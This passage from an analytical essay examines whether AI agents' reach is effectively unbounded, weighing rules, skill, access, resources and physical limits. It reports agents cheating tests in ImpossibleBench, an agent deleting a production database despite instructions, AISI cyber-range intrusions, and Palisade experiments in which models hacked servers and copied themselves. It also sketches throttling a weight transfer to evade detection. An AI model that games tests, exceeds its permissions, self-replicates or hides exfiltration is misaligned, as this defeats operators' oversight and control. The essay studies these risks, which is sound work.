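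A rule's coverage also depends on which program enforces it. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two separate layers of protection. The agent program checks each tool use against its permission rules. The operating system sandboxes the commands the agent runs and any programs they start, but not the agent's built-in file-reading tool. A user who sets up only one layer may leave open a path that the other would have blocked.

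A file may fail to serve its purpose even if nobody can alter it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have taken a shortcut. In one version, the tests were read-only and the researchers restored the originals before scoring, so edits could not count.

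Making the test files read-only reduced cheating, especially by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by changing the tests. But agents also passed by using other shortcuts that left the tests intact. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also worsened results on ordinary tasks. The read-only rule kept the files unchanged, but no file setting can ensure the honest solutions users wanted. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss this gap between a rule and its purpose as the "interpretation problem". They compare it to tax law, where lawmakers keep adding rules because taxpayers keep finding ways to comply without doing what the lawmakers wanted.

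### A policy in a prompt

Companies often put rules for an agent in its prompt, for example that it must never refund more than $500. The agent may be unable to edit this text, since the company's software supplies it at the start of each conversation. It can still break the rule, because nothing checks the refund before it goes through.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for asking a language model in its prompt to follow a rule. The model's output is partly random, so the request makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything, and argues that the company needed ordinary access control, which would have blocked the command.

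How often agents follow such rules varies widely with the model and the wording. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one harmless rule, worded in four ways, to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put a short comment in every function it added or changed, and it complied only if it did so every time. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two models with openly available parameters complied in less than 21% of sessions under every wording.

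The missing comments behind these figures are more likely oversights than signs that agents resist rules, and an agent might take more care with a rule against deleting a database. The study also tested only one sentence for each style of wording. Still, a rule gives no protection if the agent overlooks it.

Other experiments used higher-stakes rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sent an agent requests designed to make it violate a company policy. When the agent had not seen the policy, it took a forbidden action in about 98% of these cases. With the policy in its prompt, it did so in 13% to 15%, but it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on responding to security incidents and found that the same policy text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

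Better-worded instructions sometimes reduce cheating a great deal. In one set of short programming tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if the tests were faulty. On larger software projects, it still cheated in 54% of tasks under similarly strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones. Testing the prompt only on the short tasks would therefore have overstated how well such instructions work on larger projects.

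The alternative is to move the rule out of the prompt and into a program that checks each action. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. A rule that blocks an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips approval requests (Anthropic).

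This kind of enforcement need not make an agent less useful. *SOCpilot* found that automatic checks reduced risk without reducing the share of tasks that the models covered. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a program that checks agents' actions against formal rules translated from written policies, using 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Compliance improved, the agents remained as successful at their tasks, and a typical check took under a millisecond even with 32 agents working at once.

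Not every rule can move in this way. A program can compare a refund with $500, but it has no simple test for flattery or unfairness. Baracaldo recommends strict enforcement wherever people can state a rule concretely, and accepts that vaguer rules have to rely on a model's judgement. A system will therefore still be able to break some of the rules people care about most.

### Where the rule is kept

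A rule binds an agent only if something enforces it in a place where the agent cannot write. The operating system enforces the read-only mark on the file, but an agent with the right account can remove it. Nothing enforces the prompt, even if the agent cannot edit it. The Rules premise is correct about the many digital rules that do not meet this condition, but wrong about the rest, because a system cannot necessarily change a rule just because it is made of software.

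Learning does not by itself widen a system's rule scope. MuZero learned chess thoroughly but could not change its rules. The AI in the video game gained control of its score by learning a few odd button presses, but only because the game's program contained an error. Learning widens a system's rule scope when it makes the system better at finding such errors, including human ones, such as a password left in a folder or an administrator who grants a permission without checking why the agent requested it.

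## Capability scope: skill, access and resources

The Capability premise is that digital skills combine with one another and are easy to copy. That may well be true, but to achieve an outcome an agent also needs access, meaning a connection to the right machine and permission to use it, and resources such as computing power, money and time. For example, an agent that finds a database password in a folder cannot make use of it if it is unable to write a query, or if its budget runs out before the query finishes.

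Suppose the coding agent tries to refund a customer of the billing program. It has to know which command issues a refund, its account needs permission to send that command, and there has to be money to pay out. If any of these is missing, the refund fails, and more of the other two can't make up for it. Copying the agent doesn't help, because the copies have only the original's permissions.

### Counting what an agent can reach

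Computer science has a standard definition of reachability that brings the three requirements together. A state records which machines the agent controls, which permissions it holds and what resources it has left. An action is available in a state if the agent has the skill, access and resources to carry it out there. Write *s*₀ for the starting state and *a*(*s*) for the state that action *a* produces from state *s*. The agent's reach is then the smallest set *R* for which

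*s*₀ ∈ *R*, and if *s* ∈ *R* and *a* is available in *s*, then *a*(*s*) ∈ *R*.

The second condition means that *R* is closed: no available action leads out of it. The word "smallest" is needed because the set of all conceivable states is also closed, and without that word everything would count as reachable. *R* can be found by starting with *s*₀, adding every state that is one action away from a state already in the set, and repeating until no new states appear. A machine is within reach if the agent controls it in at least one of these states.

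In a hypothetical company network of seven machines, an agent starts on one called Desk. It can take over another machine if it has the right key and already controls a machine linked to the target. It also gets any key stored on a machine it takes over. For now, we assume the agent has all the skill and resources it needs.

| Machine | Link from | Key needed | Key stored there |
|---|---|---|---|
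| Desk | (start) | None | Red |
| Tests | Desk | Red | None |
| Files | Tests | Red | None |
| Build | Desk | Blue | Green |
| Database | Build | Green | None |
| Payments | Database | Green | None |
| Backup | Database | Blue | None |

With the red key, the agent can take over Tests and then Files. Build needs the blue key, which the agent has no way of getting, and the other three machines can be reached only through Build.

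If the agent has the blue key at the start, it takes over Build, finds the green key there, and goes on to Database, Payments and Backup. The blue key opens only two machines directly, but it lets the agent reach four.

In the next case, the agent keeps the blue key, but the link from Build to Database is removed. The agent still takes over Build and ends up with all three keys, but it has no route to the machines that two of them would open.

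| Network | Machines within reach | Number of machines | States in *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Desk, Tests, Files | 3 | 3 |
| Blue key added | All | 7 | 18 |
| Blue key added, link from Build to Database removed | Desk, Tests, Files, Build | 4 | 6 |

The number of states grows faster than the number of machines because the agent can combine any amount of progress on one side of the network with any amount on the other. Which link the operators remove also matters. If they had cut the link from Tests to Files, the agent with the blue key would have lost only Files.

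Limited resources can stop an agent from taking over two machines even when it could take over either one. Suppose that each takeover uses one unit of resources, and the agent has the blue key, every link and three units. It can still reach any given machine, since even Payments and Backup are only three steps away. But it can't take over both of those, because that would take four units. With two units, it can't take over either. A gap in skill removes an action, so an agent that doesn't know how to operate Build can again reach only three machines, even if it holds the blue key.

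*CyScenarioBench*, a test of AI systems by the security company Irregular, similarly uses "attack trees" that record what an attacker needs before taking each step. Irregular notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

The seven-machine count is exact because the table lists every link and key. Operators of a real network rarely have a complete list, and for some general questions about where permissions can spread, no procedure works in every case.

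### Being able to compute anything

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that, given the right program, could carry out any calculation that any other machine of its kind could. Ordinary programming languages have the same property, called computational universality. An agent that can write and run code can therefore compute anything computable, given enough memory and time.

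That condition is demanding. A program that tries every possible 128-bit encryption key is only a few lines long, but at a trillion keys per second it would take about ten billion billion years.

Even unlimited memory and time would not give the agent access to anything new. An agent in a sealed sandbox could list every possible password for the company's database up to some length, and the right one would probably be on the list. But the agent could not identify it, because only the database can confirm a password and the agent cannot contact the database. It could also simulate the whole billing system without changing what any real customer pays. Running a program in the sandbox changes only the agent's own memory. This adds a vast number of states to *R*, but the agent controls the same machines in all of them.

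An argument for unbounded reach can go wrong by inferring that a system can do anything because it can compute anything. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that a system that can write better code "might also write code to replicate itself". A program that copies files is easy to write, but it produces a working copy of the system only if another machine accepts the files and has the hardware to run them. The word "might" allows for these conditions. A less careful argument would be that the system can empty a bank account because it can write any program, including one that would empty the account if it ran on the bank's server. But being able to write that program doesn't give the system the access it needs to run it there.

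The same slide is possible with a mathematical result. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, claims to prove that an agent that improves itself fast enough will, under certain conditions, eventually become better than people at any task. He measures the capability of an agent *A* on a task *t* as

*C*(*A*; *t*) = the expected score of *A* on *t*,

averaged over random variation in the run and in the environment, and then takes a weighted average over a fixed set of tasks. Each task comes with a starting context, and the tester keeps account of what the agent spends. If the task is to reconcile a company's accounts, the tester supplies the accounts. A rising score then shows that the agent is getting better at using what it has been given, whether or not it could have obtained the accounts by itself. To measure that, the task itself has to be about gaining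 access.

### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets tasks of this kind on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model has standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

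In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

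With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also finished three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the industrial equipment.

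A model must be highly reliable to complete a long chain of steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish all 32 in 30% of attempts, and about 98% to finish in 60%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but they show how a small gain in reliability can double the completion rate.

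Models also got further when they used more tokens, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have improved beyond the 100-million-token limit. But the price of a run was low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the parameters of the last two. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, so its low price did not make up for its lack of skill. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether such a stall comes from a gap in security knowledge or an inability to keep a long plan going.

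In every attempt, AISI had already given Mythos Preview access to the network. The network had known weaknesses and no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

### A harder network

AISI then built a range called Zero Energy with stronger defences and no planted attack route. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and its goal is to gain administrator control of the research machines.

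Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results that AISI published at the start of December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
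| GPT-6.2 Astra | All | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, though this may be the time for a single run. It also quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

This is much stronger evidence for the Capability premise than The Last Ones. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They began without the permissions they needed and obtained them, even though nobody had deliberately left a way in.

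But the test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the range's setup let the models contact protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. In the seven-machine example, this is like adding a link from Desk straight to Database. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one Windows security feature. The network was small, with no real users and none of the online services that most companies rely on. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders.

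Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

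### Copying itself to another machine

If an agent could copy itself onto new machines, it could turn a little access into a lot. It would need its own parameters, a computer powerful enough to run them, the skill to install everything, and a way to keep the copy running, which costs money.

AISI tests these abilities separately, using simplified tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing the identity checks for a financial service. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of AISI's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI judged models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had seen no model spontaneously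 try to copy itself.

Scores on separate stages are weak evidence of whether an agent can complete the whole sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Even a perfect score would not prove that an agent could succeed outside the tests, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, because the tests are easier than real conditions.

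In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, the group behind the chess experiment, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a language model on it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

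| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The three Claude models almost always broke in, so the improvement from 6% to 81% came from getting better at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 had full control of the server in all 37 runs but produced a working copy in only 6. Air and colleagues attribute most of the open models' late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room in their working memory, so these agents often lacked resources rather than skill.

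The Claude models did not copy themselves. Their parameters are on servers that they cannot read from, so the researchers gave them the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. The most successful model in the experiment therefore had the skill to install a copy but no access to its own parameters. Qwen's parameters are public, and Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

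But the researchers had prepared all the machines. Each target had a single, fairly simple weakness and no further defences, and it stored a login for the whole machine where the agent could find it. The agent had each target's address, and the targets had the specialised processors and disk space that a large model needs. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and that finding reachable, vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle.

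Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, as saying that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment supports the claim about skill, but thousands of copies need thousands of suitable machines that the AI can get into, and the experiment supplied three. Other experts doubt that the models would manage this in the real world, and one critic compares the test environments to "soft jelly".

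These results weaken AISI's 2025 judgement but do not overturn it. Models can now carry out the installation stage that they used to struggle with, at least on a machine prepared in advance. The Zero Energy results suggest that some models could also get into better-defended machines, but that test did not involve copying anything.

### How far skill can replace access

Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that the harm AIs could do was limited to the "power that we put directly in their control". Zero Energy shows that this is no longer a safe assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and started without a login, but only GPT-6 Astra gained control of the research machines, because its greater skill let it obtain permissions that nobody had given it.

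In the seven-machine network, skill can substitute for a missing key only if the agent can connect to a machine with a fault it is skilled enough to exploit. Suppose the agent has only the red key, but Build has such a fault. The agent takes over Build, finds the green key and moves on to Database and Payments, which brings its total to six machines. It still can't reach Backup, which needs the blue key. If the operators then remove the link from Desk to Build, the agent's skill no longer helps, and it is back to three machines.

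The fault was there from the start, so the skilled agent could always have reached six machines. Operators who counted three had left an action off their list. Careful organisations miss faults too. When AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a test version of their own research platform, they found a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

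An agent can sometimes build on another attacker's work. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used a different model's progress on the same target, which saved it time and money. An incomplete clean-up after one attack can therefore give a less skilled agent access it could not have gained alone.

Skill is a poor substitute for access or resources. Even a skilled AI cannot send data over a link that doesn't exist, although it might persuade a person to carry the data across. It also cannot run a large model at a useful speed on a server without the right processors.

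A fault is also useful only until somebody fixes it, and simulated ranges differ most from real networks in this respect. Defenders who notice an intruder can change keys, cut links and disconnect machines during the attack, so the agent may lose a route it was relying on. RAND recommends that future tests include defenders who do this. How much difference they would make depends on their speed. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that puts the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, so a typical company might not have noticed until long after the attack was over. If the model had set off an alarm, a team that investigates every alarm within an hour would have had most of the run to stop it.

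## What "effectively unbounded" can mean, and the limits that remain

Whether limits on skill, access and resources refute the claim depends on what "effectively unbounded" means. The phrase has at least four senses, and evidence against the claim in one sense may not refute it in the others.

### Four readings

Suppose the agent repairing the billing program finds a way to issue refunds. All refunds come out of one account, and the company would consider a loss of $1 million serious harm.

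| Reading | What it means for the account | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | The agent can pay out any sum whatever | Any limit at all |
| Extendable | The account holds $50,000, but the company tops it up whenever it runs out | A ceiling that no top-up can raise |
| Beyond harm | The account holds $5 million and nobody can add to it | A limit below $1 million |
| Unknown | The account holds a fixed sum, but the people in charge do not know how much | A limit that they do know |

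The claim defined at the start uses the beyond-harm reading. An infinite account would also satisfy it, but an extendable account or one with an unknown balance might not. If the company tops up the account only once a month, the agent needs more than a year and a half to pay out $1 million, and someone will probably check the books before then. An account with an unknown balance may hold only $200.

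An unknown limit is still a reason for caution, because the people in charge can't rule out that it lies above $1 million. To rule that out, they don't need to know the exact balance, but they do need an upper bound, such as the bank's refusal to pay out more than $100,000 in total.

### Energy, distance and memory

The infinite reading is false of every physical computer. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could ever do. According to quantum mechanics, a computer with energy *E* can carry out at most

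2*E* / πħ

elementary operations per second, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If the entire kilogram counts as energy, *E* is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't help, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Memory is limited because a given amount of matter and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Lloyd's computer could store about 10³¹ bits. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits, so this computer could hold about a billion billion of them.

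These limits apply to a single kilogram of matter, and Lloyd does not claim that anyone will ever reach them. Someone can always add another kilogram, so "effectively unbounded" can still mean "always extendable". But the total is finite at any given date, since no system can use matter so far away that light has not had time to travel between them.

Ordinary chips face a different energy limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere. If it does not move to another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least

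*k* × *T* × ln 2

joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the cost, but today's chips erase bits constantly.

They also use far more energy than the minimum, according to estimates by Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*.

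| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, in theory | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching a transistor reliably, in theory | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | About 140 |
| Switching one of today's best transistors | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000–17,000 |
| One arithmetic operation on an AI processor, whole system | 10⁻¹¹–10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5–35 billion |

The last row is so far from the minimum partly because one arithmetic operation takes thousands of switches, and because moving data to and from memory uses a lot of energy. For single switches, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a wider but compatible range of a thousand to a million times the minimum.

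Engineers can probably close only part of this gap with conventional digital chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the best efficiency such chips could reach, counting the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. The central estimate is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has on average for graphics processors, chips would reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100. Different designs might go further. Mamaluy and colleagues hope that analogue circuits, which replace thousands of switches with a few transfers of charge, could use 100 to 10,000 times less energy per operation than today's systems.

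The limit on conventional chips also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the chips became free and the electricity for the same work fell 207-fold, the total would drop from $33,000 to about $15, a factor of roughly 2,200. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of falling computing costs implies a factor of about a million over ten years. At constant energy prices, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 500.

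None of this keeps an AI below human ability. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware" and notes that the human brain runs on only about 20 watts. An H100 draws 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Human intelligence can clearly run on very little power, and people have used that intelligence to do a great deal of harm.

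Distance imposes a delay that no improvement in hardware can remove. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, which light covers in 57 milliseconds in a vacuum and about 85 in optical fibre. An H100 goes through about 100 million clock cycles in 57 milliseconds, so copies of a system on two continents can't work together as closely as processors in one building. A calculation that needed a million exchanges between the two cities, each depending on the one before, would spend at least 31 hours waiting for signals.

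But copies can work on separate tasks and compare results occasionally, and then the delay slows them little. The delay also gives defenders hardly any advantage, since a person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light.

### Problems that faster computers do not solve

Some limits come from mathematics and would apply even to Lloyd's computer. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The best-known example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. For related reasons, no agent can have a method that always correctly determines whether a program has a fault.

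This limit applies to general methods, and an agent may still solve the particular cases it meets. The coding agent has to understand only one billing program, and an attacker may need only one fault. The models that broke into the Zero Energy network did so without a method that works on every network.

Other problems are solvable in principle, but brute force becomes hopeless as they grow. For example, an agent that plans a van's delivery route by checking every possible sequence of stops, even at a trillion sequences per second, could not finish in a practical amount of time if there were many stops.

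| Stops | Possible orders | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 microseconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 28 days |
| 25 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 490,000 years |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 8.4 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 stops in the time this one takes to handle 20. Running a thousand copies of the agent is no better, since together they do the same work as the faster computer.

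The problem is easier than the table makes it look. Better methods rule out most orders without checking them, and others quickly find a route almost as short as the best one. Mathematicians have not proved that a fast exact method is impossible. An agent can usually do harm, deliberately or by accident, without finding the best possible answer.

Encryption offers much better protection because an almost correct key is useless. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). Even at 10²⁰ keys per second, a hundred million times faster than the search described earlier, trying them all would take about 10¹¹ years, roughly eight times the age of the universe. *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, an Ars Technica article about a widely used encryption standard, estimates that all the computing power devoted to Bitcoin mining in 2026 would need about 9 billion years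 to try every key.

The energy required is just as prohibitive. Testing a key takes many transistor switches, but even if it took only one switch of one of today's best transistors, the whole search would use about 10²² joules, more than fifteen times the world's annual energy consumption.

A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm would need only about 2⁶⁴ steps to search all 128-bit keys. But the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda points out that splitting this search among machines speeds it up much less than splitting an ordinary search. An ordinary search runs 65,536 times faster on 65,536 computers, because each takes an equal share of the keys. If 65,536 quantum computers split the search, each still has 2¹¹² keys to cover, which takes 2⁵⁶ steps, so the search runs only 256 times faster.

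All these figures apply only if the attacker has to search for the key. A stolen key works on the first attempt, however long it is, so the US standards institute NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* cover how to protect keys. An agent may find a key in a folder, as in the seven-machine network, or persuade someone to hand it over. It may not need the key at all if it can use an account that is allowed to read the file, because the company's software will decrypt the file for it.

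Faulty software can also make the search much shorter. Suppose a program is meant to choose from 2¹²⁸ keys, but an error in how it generates random numbers limits it to 2⁴⁰. An attacker who knows about the error and tries a billion keys per second will finish within about 18 minutes. Other faults, such as the one AISI staff found in their own research platform, let an attacker in without breaking any key.

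Encryption therefore limits what an agent can achieve with computing power alone, but it is much less reliable against an agent that can look for keys and mistakes.

### Copying a large model

An agent usually meets practical limits long before physical or mathematical ones. Suppose a system with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has permission to read them and tries to copy itself to another data centre. The Claude models in Palisade's experiment did not have permission to read their own parameters.

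The file is 1,050 gigabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would transfer it in about 2.3 hours. To run at a useful speed, the copy has to hold all its parameters in the memory of accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models. If each has 80 gigabytes, thirteen provide only 1,040 gigabytes, so the copy needs at least fourteen. Fourteen would leave 70 gigabytes for the text it is working on and its intermediate results, which may not be enough for a long task.

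The system could make itself smaller by rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It would then fit on seven accelerators, and the transfer would take half as long.

| Connection speed | Transfer time at one byte per parameter | Transfer time at half a byte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
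| 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |

A smaller model is much easier to copy and run. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread across four countries in Palisade's demonstration, has 27 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fit on a single accelerator and cross a one-gigabit connection in less than four minutes. But Qwen3.6-27B broke into its target much less often than the Claude models, so a system small enough to spread easily may lack the skill to get into many machines.

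Fourteen H100s would cost $420,000 at the 2023 price. They draw 9.8 kilowatts, which costs about $24 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that cooling and power delivery add another 10% to 50%. If the owner spreads the purchase over five years, hardware and electricity cost about $250 a day. A system that can earn or steal money can afford this. A thousand copies would be much harder to pay for, because they would need 14,000 accelerators worth $420 million and nearly 10 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 8,000 American homes use on average.

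A copy could also run on someone else's accelerators without paying for them. It would have to find fourteen that are connected closely enough to work together, and the owner may notice the slowdown or a higher electricity bill. If AI becomes cheaper to run, that won't necessarily leave more accelerators idle. *Photons = Tokens* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that cost about a tenth as much to run as its competitors. According to the paper, people responded by using AI for many more tasks, so total energy use did not fall.

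The transfer may attract attention, since 2.3 hours of outgoing traffic at full speed is unusual on many networks. The system could hide it by using only 1% of the connection, but copying would then take nearly ten days. A typical company needs about that long to detect an intruder, according to the Mandiant figure that Air and colleagues cite. A company that watches traffic from the machines that store its models could notice much sooner.

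These obstacles limit how fast a large system can spread, but a single copy may be enough to cause harm. A command to delete a database is less than a hundred bytes long and needs no new accelerators, so an agent that already has permission to send it faces none of the obstacles in the copying example.

### The objection from economics and physics

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that an AI with unlimited power would defy both economics and physics. According to Georgia Tech, he holds that the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. An AI that escaped human control would also need power, infrastructure and some way of acting physically, and a data centre cannot provide these without people. *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024),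 a post from Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, calls it unrealistic to assume that a machine's ability to calculate, however great, would give it unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

Mueller also thinks that people can correct a system that misbehaves. One of his examples is an AI in a boat-racing video game that earned more points by going round in circles than by finishing the race. He blames the scoring, which programmers can fix. That works in a game, where the programmers can see the boat circling and are free to change the scoring, but it is less reassuring for an unmonitored agent that is spending a company's money.

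Mueller is right if "effectively unbounded" means infinite. Few people defend that reading, though, and even Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, rule out omnipotence.

A catastrophe doesn't require infinite power. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a similar point in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments for dismissing the danger. Some sceptics say that AI threatens humanity only if a long series of conditions holds. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already does harm, and that even a benign system can be disastrous in the wrong hands. This shows that a limited system can be harmful, but not that the harm would be catastrophic, which is what the sceptics doubt.

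The figures for energy and cost also support the reply. Lloyd's limit is too high to keep any computer below a dangerous level, and the human brain shows that intelligence needs little energy. Money isn't always an obstacle either, since breaking into the Zero Energy network typically cost GPT-6.2 Astra only $168. An AI can do this kind of harm before it reaches the limits that Mueller describes.

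These limits matter more for harm that depends on many copies, years of operation or control of a whole economy. An AI that needs 14,000 accelerators has to obtain them, power them and replace them when they fail. Mueller's economic argument is stronger than his argument from physics because shortages of processors and power can stop a system at a scale that people might plausibly reach.

Economic limits change, which makes oversight harder. Prices fall, connections get faster and developers find ways to make models smaller. If a company had concluded that the trillion-parameter system could run only on clusters of at least fourteen accelerators, rounding each parameter to half a byte would have doubled the number of copies each cluster could hold. The system could also have run on clusters of as few as seven, so the company would have had to monitor those too.

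## How a digital system differs from a robot

The Physical premise is that a digital system has no constraint comparable to a robot's body. It combines the idea that a body limits a robot in ways that don't apply to software with the idea that a system without a body can still do whatever it needs to in the physical world.

### Trials, resets and repairs

Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts to learn to put a parcel on a shelf, and each attempt takes 30 seconds. One robot working without a break needs about 83 hours. A thousand simulated robots running at real speed make ten attempts each and finish in five minutes. A thousand physical robots would be just as fast, but somebody would have to buy them, house them and put the parcels back after every attempt.

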